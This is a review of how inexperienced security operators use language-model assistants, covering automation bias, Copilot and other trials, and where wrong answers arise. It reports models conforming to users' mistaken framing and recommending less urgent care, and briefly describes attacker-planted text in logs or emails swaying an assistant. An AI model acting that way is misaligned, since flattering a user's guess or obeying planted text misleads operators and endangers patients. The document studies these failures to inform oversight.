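# Inexperienced security operators and language-model assistants: errors, overtrust, skill loss and oversight

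## How a language-model assistant stands between an operator and the security tools

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. Every day it handles alerts, which are automatic notices that an event, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a program starting to encrypt files, has matched a detection rule. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people who handle alerts have increasingly done so by talking to a language model. The model reads the alert, writes the search, explains the results and proposes a response, which the person approves or rejects.

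Some operators have years of training. Others are novice operators, who must make security decisions without the training to check them unaided. They include interns, new analysts and IT generalists on night duty. For an expert, the model's answer is one more thing to check, but a novice operator may have no other way to interpret the evidence. The novice's decision therefore depends heavily on whether the answer is right and how willing the novice is to doubt it.

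### From alert to containment

Most alerts turn out to be false alarms. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) draws on about fourteen months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university, during which two doctoral students on the research team worked regular shifts. Most of the analysts there were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week. Detection systems raised alerts continuously, and each one needed alert triage, in which an analyst decides whether the alert shows a real intrusion or a harmless event that happened to fit a rule, and whether somebody more senior should see it.

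A typical alert there required a chain of lookups, each depending on the one before. The analyst checked outside reputation services to see whether the internet address in the alert had a bad history, then searched the central log store for the internal machine that had contacted it. Another tool matched that machine's temporary network address to a device, and another linked the device to a person. The systems were not connected, so the analyst copied values from one browser tab to the next and waited. Banstola and colleagues observed that judging whether the alert was an intrusion took up a small part of the time.

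If the alert looks real, the next step is containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by isolating a machine from the network or disabling an account. Containment is quick to order, but it interrupts any legitimate work that uses the machine or account.

### One exchange, step by step

In this invented case, an IT generalist is alone on night duty at a regional hospital. Crowley (2026) notes in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey of 444 security staff for the training company SANS Institute, that organisations often outsource off-hours monitoring, but this hospital has not. At 2.40 a.m. an alert reports an unusual remote login on a ward workstation linked to the medication records. The generalist has an assistant, a language model that answers questions about security data and proposes actions but leaves the decision to a person. The generalist asks it whether the login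 is a problem.

Security tools do not accept questions in ordinary language, so the assistant turns the question into a query, a formal search request. Here the query covers all remote logins to this workstation in the past 24 hours, with the account, source address and time of each. It already reflects several choices, such as searching 24 hours instead of a week and one workstation instead of the whole ward. A trained analyst could read the query and object to these choices, but the generalist may never open the panel that shows it.

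The tools run the query and return three rows of data. All three logins came from an account belonging to the supplier of the medication software and used the correct password. The assistant summarizes the rows, reporting that the supplier's account connected from a new address, the machine shows no sign of malware, and the pattern fits remote maintenance. It then advises that the login is probably harmless and the alert can be closed. The only step left to the generalist is approval, which takes one click.

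A technician doing unannounced maintenance and an intruder using the technician's password would leave the same three log lines. The operator could tell them apart only with information from outside the logs, such as by checking a maintenance calendar or phoning the supplier.

### Chatbots, built-in assistants and agents

Assistants differ in how much of this exchange they carry out. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT in a browser, has no connection to the security tools. The operator copies a log line or a command into the window, reads the explanation and goes back to the tools to act, so the model works only from what the operator thought to paste. An assistant built into a security product, such as Microsoft's Security Copilot, can search the organisation's data itself, and the whole hospital exchange then takes place in one window. A novice operator does not need to know which logs matter,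 but this also means that no person has chosen the evidence the assistant uses.

Some assistants handle only one step of the work. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC. They and the staff built separate tools for writing queries, finding out what machines the company had, and tracing an incident to its cause.

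An agent goes further than any of these and takes action itself, such as closing an alert or disconnecting a machine. The security industry uses the word loosely. Banstola and colleagues call their system agentic because it uses the result of each lookup to choose the next. But judged by its power to change things, which is what matters for safety, it is an assistant. All its tools are read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but alters nothing, and the analyst still closes the ticket.

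### When a security decision is also a safety decision

A wrong decision about an alert on an office laptop leads to lost working hours or data. The decision also affects safety when someone's health depends on the machine, as it can in hospitals and in operational technology (OT), the computer systems that control physical processes such as water treatment or power supply. National agencies have written guidance on AI specifically for OT. An assistant may have little OT data to read. Only 45% of the respondents in Crowley's survey said their SOC at least partly monitored OT and similar equipment, and the absence of alerts from an unmonitored machine is not evidence that it is safe.

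In the invented case, isolating the workstation would cut off a possible intruder but might also stop a nurse from checking a dose at three in the morning. If the login was hostile and the generalist closes the alert, an intruder stays in the hospital's network with a route to its medication records. Leaving the alert for the day shift would keep that route open at least until then.

In July 2024, a defensive tool stopped hospital work. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs on customers' computers and watches them for attacks, and on 19 July the company sent out an update to Falcon's detection content. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) of its investigation, the program expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, and the mismatch made the program read memory outside its bounds, which crashed Windows. By the timings in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames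 outage on content configuration update*, the faulty file was live for 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, under 1% of all Windows machines, as reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

After the file was withdrawn, staff still had to repair the crashed computers by hand, one at a time. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals by probing their internet addresses every few hours before, during and after the event. Of 2,232 hospitals with available data, 759 (34%) had disruptions. The researchers examined 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 as patient-facing, including portals for patient records, imaging systems and fetal monitoring. More than half of the disrupted services were unrelated to care or could not be identified. Most hospital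 services recovered within six hours, though about 8% of outages lasted more than two days. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled elective and non-emergency surgery, according to Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

Tully and colleagues had no data on clinical outcomes, so the outage's effect on patients is unknown. The outage began with a faulty file, not a misjudged alert, but it is relevant here because an operator who isolates a computer deliberately does something close to what that file did by accident to millions, and the two look alike to ward staff. CrowdStrike's remedies included releasing updates in stages and giving customers more control over when they arrive, but an operator who isolates a machine at night has no such stages to go through.

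Failing to act can do far more harm. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike incident, reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital onto emergency downtime procedures, they last more than 24 days on average. The systematic review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* includes the case of Dax General Hospital in France, where ransomware wiped out the digital trail for sterilised equipment. Staff could no longer verify that instruments were safe, and surgery had to stop for some patients. But most alerts are false, so a hospital that always isolated first and checked afterwards would keep cutting off its own wards, nearly always unnecessarily, even though isolation causes hours of disruption and an attack can cause weeks.

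### Names for the errors

A false positive is a harmless event judged an attack, and a false negative is an attack judged harmless. The base rate is the share of all events or alerts that are real attacks. If 5 alerts in 1,000 are real, an operator who calls all 1,000 harmless will be right 995 times and miss every attack. A high rate of correct answers therefore proves little by itself.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, as when the generalist disables a nurse's account because the assistant wrongly recommended it. It also leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when the generalist overlooks a second strange login that the summary left out. Overtrust is trust in an aid that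 exceeds its actual reliability on the task. If an aid has been right about phishing emails for months, an operator can come to trust it too much on remote logins.

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many earlier ones needed no action. Operators can develop it without using an assistant, and it gives overworked operators a reason to welcome any tool meant to clear the queue.

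### Who uses these tools, and for what

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look at everyday use. It covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, typed into GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. This was a general chatbot in the sense above, with no access to the internet or the company's security systems, and analysts could not paste confidential data into it. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about commands, usually what a given command did. Rewording and correcting text accounted for 22%, and code, scripts and search patterns for 11%. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

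Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. That seems fair for this group, but the study is weak evidence about novice operators. All 45 participants volunteered, all but three interns or trainees had three to five years of experience, and one person typed about 600 of the queries. The 4% figure also covers only what the analysts asked for. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour as well, and many answers went on to describe risks and recommend next steps. Operators can therefore receive a verdict, or something close to one, without asking for it, and inexperienced operators are the least able to judge whether it is right.

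*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides broader but less precise evidence, drawn from 892 relevant posts on three Reddit cybersecurity forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 410 posts that discussed particular tools, 60% mentioned general-purpose models and 44% mentioned security products; ChatGPT appeared in 90 posts and Security Copilot in 40. Triage and incident response were the most discussed uses, appearing in 139 of 325 posts about uses. But they made up only 18% of posts describing uses already adopted, behind scripts and queries (28%) and reports and documentation (26%). People seem to have started with tasks whose results they could easily check.

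Most posters also kept a person in charge. Some talked an investigation through with a model, while others had it do a first sort of the alerts and then approved or rejected the result. Only five posts described full autonomy, including one from a self-described security chief whose system could isolate machines and disable accounts on its own. Among posts that revealed whether the writer had adopted such tools, the share reporting active use rose from 27% between November 2023 and September 2024 to 58% over the following eleven months, although the first figure comes from only 26 posts. The appeal is largely speed, and one senior analyst wrote that triage time had dropped from around 45 minutes to under two. Nath and colleagues could not verify posters' jobs or employers, and caution that Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than the profession at large.

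Surveys reach more people, but their results seem at first to contradict each other. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools. *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a similar figure from another 2026 SANS survey, in which active use rose from 50% to 78% in a year. Yet *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), from the professional certification body ISC2, cites a 2025 study in which just 28% of organisations had integrated AI tools into their security operations. Much of the difference is probably between individual use and official adoption. Only 36% of Crowley's respondents had built the tools into a defined workflow, and most of the others used them individually, without consistent validation. In May 2026, ISC2 also asked 856 professionals who use AI how often they had to act on its security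 outputs without fully understanding how these were produced. Of these, 24% said often or very often, and another 40% said sometimes.

AI use is hardest to measure in small organisations, where a generalist is most likely to face an alert alone. In a survey of 436 professionals (ISC2, 2025), 20% of organisations with fewer than 100 staff actively used AI security tools, compared with 37% of those with more than 10,000, and 23% of the smallest had no plans even to evaluate them. Adoption did not rise steadily with size, as it was 33% in organisations with 100 to 499 staff but 20% in those with 500 to 2,499, and 436 answers spread over five size bands are too few for fine comparisons. The survey covered tools that security teams had integrated into their operations, so it would not count an administrator who pastes a log line into a free chatbot.

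## How much assistants help inexperienced users

A generalist alone at night usually has no other help, so an assistant that is often wrong can still be worth having if it leads to better decisions than the generalist would make unaided. Most of the experiments on this question come from Microsoft, and their results favour its own product, Security Copilot.

### Microsoft's trial with novices and professionals

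Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on two groups in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*. In October 2023 they tested 149 people without security expertise, whom they paid the rate for basic IT skills and considered comparable to interns and new hires. That winter they tested 147 professionals, most with more than four years' experience.

Every participant worked in a test copy of Microsoft Defender, a tool for investigating attacks. A randomly chosen half also had Copilot built into it, so a difference between the two halves can be attributed to Copilot. The data showed two staged attacks, one in which an intruder spread ransomware from machine to machine and one in which a fraudster sent emails from a hijacked mailbox. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote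 a summary of what had happened.

| Average score (maximum) | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts (5) | 2.87 | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
| Incident facts (5) | 2.88 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Response (5) | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| Overall, multiple choice (15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in summary (15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

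Novices with Copilot scored 35% higher overall than novices without it, and slightly higher than professionals without it. Copilot raised professionals' overall scores by 7%. At equal accuracy, it made novices about 26% faster and professionals about 23% faster. The three section scores do not add up to the overall score, probably because the averages do not cover exactly the same people.

The response questions matter most for containment. On these, Copilot did not improve the professionals' accuracy and made them 26% slower, which Edelman and colleagues attribute to Copilot often taking 20 seconds or more to open. Novices with Copilot scored well above the professionals, but they had probably not become better than experienced analysts at responding to an attack. They may have followed Copilot's guidance more readily, and that guidance may have matched the answer key, but the published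 scores are not enough to test this explanation.

### IT administrators and live operations

Microsoft's next trial was closer to the work of a generalist on night duty. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, recruited 182 freelancers and analysed the work of 181, of whom 49 had at most a year's experience in managing both devices and user accounts. They did everyday administrative tasks, such as finding out why someone could not sign in or why a laptop broke company policy. Participants with Copilot scored 35% higher and needed 30% less time at equal accuracy.

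The advantage was largest in work that required searching and summarizing. In free-text answers, participants with Copilot reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts. They also scored 22% higher on select-all-that-apply questions. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, their gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, and they took 25% longer, though the extra time was mostly on the first question. Less experienced participants seemed to gain more accuracy, but the difference between experience levels was not statistically significant. A quarter of the control group used some other AI tool, usually ChatGPT, so the trial measured what Copilot added to whatever help people already had.

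In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested a Microsoft product for managing the rules on who may sign in and under what conditions. Microsoft calls it an agent, but in the trial it only made suggestions. The 79 participants who could see the suggestions were 48% more accurate than the 83 who could not, and 43% faster at equal accuracy.

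Only five of the 162 participants had less than a year's experience, so the result is weak evidence about beginners. The hardest task was finding missing security rules. It was scored from 0 to 1, based on both the gaps people found and the false ones they named. The suggestions raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.46, which is a large improvement but still a poor result. Microsoft has also run a trial of a phishing triage agent, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025).

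Random assignment supports a causal claim about these tasks in these test environments. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared real SOCs at 89 organisations that had started using Copilot with those at 88 similar organisations that had not. The time taken to resolve incidents did not fall significantly more among adopters in the first two months, but from the third month it was 30% shorter, a result that was only just statistically significant. Bono, Grana and Xu warn that an organisation may buy Copilot at the same time as it hires more analysts, and that the buyers are probably those with the most to gain, so the study shows an association rather than a causal effect. Resolution time also doesn't measure accuracy, since incidents closed quickly but wrongly lower the average too.

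In a follow-up, *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) counted incidents that analysts closed and later reopened, as a sign of accuracy. They estimated that Copilot's adopters were 68% less likely to reopen an incident. When they included organisations with unusually high reopening rates, which they had first left out, the estimate fell to 19% and was no longer statistically significant. Counting reopened incidents also misses the worst mistake, an attack that someone closes as harmless and nobody looks at again. Neither study of live operations separated novice operators from experienced ones.

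### A small comparison with students

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, provide evidence from outside Microsoft. Eleven master's students with a background in cybersecurity did six security tasks unaided, while ten others could use any language model. The clearest benefit came on an easy task, recognising that a legitimate email was not phishing. Only 18% of the unaided group did so, against 88% of the group with a model. Students with a model also ranked passwords more accurately and more often favoured proportionate responses, such as isolating the affected machines, over blocking all internet access.

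The help was uneven on the hard tasks. Students with a model sensibly matched automated response to attacks that flood a service with traffic, but they often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against threats it does little to stop. Several of them also chose the wrong defence on another hard question. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that fluent answers can hide a lack of understanding.

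With groups of ten and eleven, one student shifts a group's result by nine or ten percentage points. The gap on the legitimate email is hard to attribute to chance, but a comparison this small would usually miss even an improvement from 50% to 80% correct. The paper does not report assigning students at random, and the unaided group was on average more than four years older. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about resilience, the ability to recover from stress, did better with a model, but that finding rests on ten people whose resilience scores barely differed. The study suggests where models help and where they mislead, but it cannot establish the size of either effect.

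### What the higher scores leave open

Novices can raise their average score by copying an assistant's answers without using judgement. In Microsoft's first trial, novices earned 48% of the available multiple-choice points without Copilot and 64% with it, but they could have made the same improvement by blindly copying an assistant that was right 64% of the time. To tell copying from judgement, experimenters have to make the assistant wrong on purpose in some cases and count how many people follow it. None of the Microsoft trials described here did this.

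As Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, the tasks were also "closely linked to Copilot's capabilities", and real work would match those capabilities less closely. Participants given a multiple-choice question knew what they had to answer, whereas the hospital generalist in the earlier example had to realise that the decisive information was outside the logs and that somebody should phone the supplier. Both attacks were real within the trial's scenario, so the trial did not test whether Copilot helps people dismiss false alarms, which make up most of a SOC's work.

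The scores for the written summaries deserve the least weight. Edelman and colleagues had a language model check each summary for 15 key facts but did not ask it to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with all 15 facts and an invented one could get full marks for content. Participants could also paste in Copilot's own summary. Novices with Copilot included far more of the facts than professionals with Copilot did, perhaps because the novices pasted more.

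Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran the trials and chose the tasks, the comparison and the scoring. This does not make the results false, and Edelman and colleagues published several findings unfavorable to Copilot. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, classes the first trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own product that nobody has independently replicated.

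### Time saved and time people thought they saved

Novices with Copilot believed that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about 5 minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues explain part of the gap by the fact that many unaided participants seem to have given up and guessed or left questions blank, which takes little time. Copilot users may also have been estimating how long they would have needed to do equally well without it. Even so, the authors conclude that users overestimated the saving about sevenfold.

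The figure of 26% faster comes from an attempt to correct for people giving up. The researchers fitted a straight line to the unaided group,

T = α + βA,

where T is the time a person took, A is that person's score, and α and β are numbers estimated from the data. They then put the Copilot group's average score into the equation to predict how long the unaided group would have needed to reach it, and compared this with the time the Copilot group actually took. The correction is reasonable, since a fast guess is no sign of efficiency. But it assumes that novices can buy accuracy with time, and someone who cannot read an attacker's script may not understand it after another half hour. Among Bono and Xu's administrators, the assumption failed on the multiple-choice questions, where unaided people who spent longer tended to score lower.

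Users also overestimated the time saved where researchers had corrected for accuracy, so people giving up cannot fully explain the overestimates. Bono and Xu calculated that Copilot saved their administrators about 18 minutes, but 65% of its users put the saving at more than 20 minutes and 42% at more than 30. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, one analyst reported saving ten minutes per ticket. That analyst's median time with the tool was nearly 21 minutes, compared with an estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket by hand and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The recorded times included interruptions, so the comparison is rough. Still, asking users how much time an assistant saves is likely to give too high a figure, so managers should measure it instead.

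The novices with Copilot also felt more capable. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how inadequate they had felt at 32 on average, compared with 52 for those without it. Feeling more capable may benefit someone handling an attack alone, but a supervisor can't tell from these ratings whether the answers were right.

### Newer models

The first trial tested a product from 2023, and its figures are now mainly of historical interest, but people still rely on them. *From Hype to ROI* (October 2026), a paper on the economics of language models in security, notes that no standard benchmark measures their efficiency in security operations, and takes its estimate of a 22–30% time saving from Microsoft's trial and live data. Its model also includes the time an operator spends on a wrong answer and then on redoing the work, which the trials did not measure directly. A novice who never notices the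 error doesn't redo the work, so the error looks like a time saving if only speed is measured.

Results can go out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier trial by their research institute, RAND, in which chatbots from August 2025 gave people no significant help with a set of hacking challenges. In April 2026 an agent solved every one of those challenges in under an hour with little guidance. The agent used newer models and could also run commands itself, which a chatbot user has to do by hand. Success in these attack exercises does not show that a novice would triage alerts well.

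The way beginners ask for help may now limit them more than the models do. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour contest of security puzzles. Novices left necessary details out of their requests, and some kept repeating a question in the hope of a better answer. AI agents working alone on the same puzzles beat most of the human teams. Yet some people with little or no relevant knowledge learned enough from the assistant to solve puzzles they could not otherwise have attempted. Unlike Microsoft's participants, these users ended with lower expectations of AI. A contest rejects a wrong answer at once, but an operator who wrongly closes an alert may get no sign of the mistake.

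A larger contest suggests that AI helps weaker teams most, although teams chose whether to use it. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a March 2026 report from Hack The Box, which sells security training, found that 120 teams with AI agents had on average 3.2 times the solve rate of 958 teams without them. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. Across all teams, it was 1.68 in forensics, which is probably the category closest to investigating an alert. Hack The Box warns that beginners can produce more with AI without becoming more skilled.

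*Beyond the Hype* (2025) is a more recent randomised comparison of defensive work, but it also involved a vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced it with Dropzone AI. Analysts using Dropzone's product investigated alerts 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately than those without it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that the 148 participants already worked in SOC and incident-response roles and that each investigated two alerts. The study is therefore weak evidence about untrained users.

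Much current research tests models without human users. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), for example, tests 11 language models on work expected of a junior analyst. Such tests show what a model can do, but not whether a beginner would ask it the right question or notice a bad answer.

Banstola and colleagues studied analysts using 2026 models on real alerts and estimated that the three heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time. The study had no control group, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the tool. The researchers gave the tool only to analysts whom the SOC's managers judged more experienced, all with at least six months there, to reduce the risk that someone would miss an error in its output. This excluded the newest analysts, who might have needed the most help.

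## How a wrong answer arises in the conversation

Facts can be lost when an operator describes a problem, reads the reply or acts on it, and also inside the assistant, between the search and the summary. In the hospital example, the generalist read that the supplier's login was consistent with remote maintenance and that the workstation showed no sign of malware. If an intruder had stolen the supplier's password, the assistant could still have given the same reassuring answer for several different reasons. Small changes to the example show what an expert would have noticed in each case.

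### A medical trial that located the losses

The best measurements come from medicine, where an untrained person may also have to judge how urgent a situation is after describing it to a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial with 1,298 adults living in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

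When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

In the transcripts, the models suggested a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so nearly a third of cases went wrong before the participant saw a good suggestion. In at least as many cases, the participant saw a relevant condition but still answered wrongly. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the good suggestions hardly better than chance.

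The scoring probably widens the gap between the models alone and people using them, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing what to do is closer to a containment decision than naming a condition is, and the models alone scored lower on it. They chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

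Microsoft's novices, by contrast, did gain from Copilot. One likely reason is that Copilot could fetch the incident data itself, so less depended on what they typed. Medical students have had mixed results with language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. But in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial, access to a model did not make student teams faster or more accurate in simulated emergencies. Observers suspected that badly worded requests were the reason, but nobody measured how well the requests were worded.

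The Oxford trial ran in 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer models and human participants. Later studies mostly test the models alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) objects that such tests start from a case already put into words. Even then, newer models make mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

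Simulated users are a poor substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to theirs.

### What the operator leaves out or suggests

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, although the participant had received the whole scenario in writing. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in answer to a question from the model. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and a novice operator may similarly not know which details of an alert matter.

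Suppose a nurse phoned the generalist at half past one to say that the pointer on the ward workstation was moving by itself. The generalist assumed the mouse was faulty and did not think to mention the call to the assistant an hour later. An experienced analyst would have connected the call with the remote login at once.

The assistant could have asked whether anyone had noticed anything odd about the machine, and such questions can help a great deal. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks users for missing personal details before passing their query to a chatbot. On 1,034 symptom queries, the exact diagnosis ranked first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases, depending on the chatbot, compared with at most 11.0% for two other methods.

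Operators can also steer the answer by how they phrase a question. Several participants in the Oxford trial asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" The generalist might similarly ask, "This is just the supplier doing maintenance, isn't it?"

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) measured the effect with 1,273 exam cases and a simulated patient who insisted on a wrong diagnosis but supplied the facts. Six models lost between 7 and 39 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64.0% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing among four options. This fall in accuracy is better evidence of conformity than the kind of errors the models made. More than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's favoured diagnosis, which Zuo and colleagues take as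 a sign of conformity, but errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would match it a third of the time.

The stronger models in that study were mostly harder to influence, and current models are stronger still. Even so, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, could be influenced in the same way. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports the original test, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* summarises its result. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The 95% confidence interval is 3.7 to 36.6, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

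An expert is more likely to ask what an intruder with this password would have done next and whether the logs show any of it.

### What the query misses

An assistant can weigh only the data that its searches return. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) shows how much this limit matters. The researchers, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, ran the same four inexpensive models with and without a fixed sequence of investigative steps. In their data, an attacker scanned a web server, guessed passwords and tried to get in.

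Without the sequence, each of the four models received a vague alert and a summary of the network logs, and none recognised the attack in any run, according to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*. With the sequence, the model first chose from four ready-made database queries, could add one of its own, and picked keywords for a text search. In a second call, it summarised the results. In a third, it either gave a verdict or sent the case back for one more round. With these steps, the models recognised the attack in 93% of runs on average.

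Much of the improvement from 0% to 93% may come simply from getting the evidence, since without the sequence the models saw only an overview. Eilertsen and colleagues also drew their logs from a single attack and a single quiet period. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack in all 100 runs, which shows consistency on only one case. It also labelled every harmless case uncertain, so in a working SOC every false alarm would go to a person.

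Ready-made queries at least guard against badly written ones. If the assistant in the hospital wrote its own query and asked only for successful logins to the one workstation, the result would leave out forty failed attempts on other machines in the ward during the preceding hour. The generalist would see only the three rows returned, while an expert who opened the query would notice the filter and remove it.

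### When a search finds nothing

A search can come back empty because nothing happened, because it looked in the wrong place, or because the data source was down. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested how language-model agents handle empty results. The agents investigated 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario and either dismissed each one or passed it on. With each of five common ways of organising their reasoning, the agents missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. When searches for surrounding activity returned no records, agents using four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack-related alerts.

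The overall miss rates are a poor guide to attacks in general, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about faulty web requests. No harmless alert in the sample triggered either rule. In hindsight, an analyst who escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have beaten every system in the study, including the improved one that Tsegai and colleagues designed. But treating an empty result as reassurance would be a mistake with any kind of attack.

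Suppose the monitoring program on the ward workstation stopped sending records at five to two. The assistant searches for malware alerts after that time, finds none, and writes that the machine shows no sign of malware. An expert would ask when the machine last reported, because an intruder may have switched the monitoring off. The generalist has no reason to ask unless the assistant mentions that the records stopped.

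### Reassurance from other tools

Assistants also read the output of other security tools, and that output can be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied models that check program code for security flaws using notes from a scanner. They took pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired, and altered the notes. Some flawed functions came with a false assurance that the missing safety check was there, and some repaired ones came with a false alarm that it was missing. As a baseline, the models also saw true notes about the same lines of code.

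Liu and Gao first used four model configurations to explore how false assurances affect the detection of real flaws, then ran seven new models to confirm the effect. In four of those seven, false assurances cut detection by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

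During an ordinary review, one DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each note separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could mostly tell that an assurance was false, but often did not check unless asked. Unlike an alarm, an assurance gives the model nothing specific to look for and suggests that the work has been done.

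The effect varied between models. It had little room to appear in those that called nearly every function flawed, and one of the seven new models showed no asymmetry. The researchers also wrote the false notes themselves and showed each function in isolation, so the figures may not apply to alerts. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed very effective on the first set of functions, but the result did not replicate on a second set. An operator therefore cannot rely on a sentence in the prompt to fix the problem.

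At the hospital, the remote-access system might label the supplier's session "trusted partner" because the account is on an approved list. The assistant repeats the label as evidence that the login is legitimate. An expert knows that an account's presence on the list doesn't confirm who is logging in with it.

An assistant may read text that an attacker planted to influence its answer, because emails, documents and some log entries contain words that outsiders chose. In the earlier studies of code review that Liu and Gao cite, planted text hid real flaws in some experiments but had no significant effect on leading models in another, so it is unclear how large the danger is. An experienced analyst knows which records an outsider can write to, but in a summary the attacker's words can look just like the hospital's own data.

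### Knowledge that is in no log

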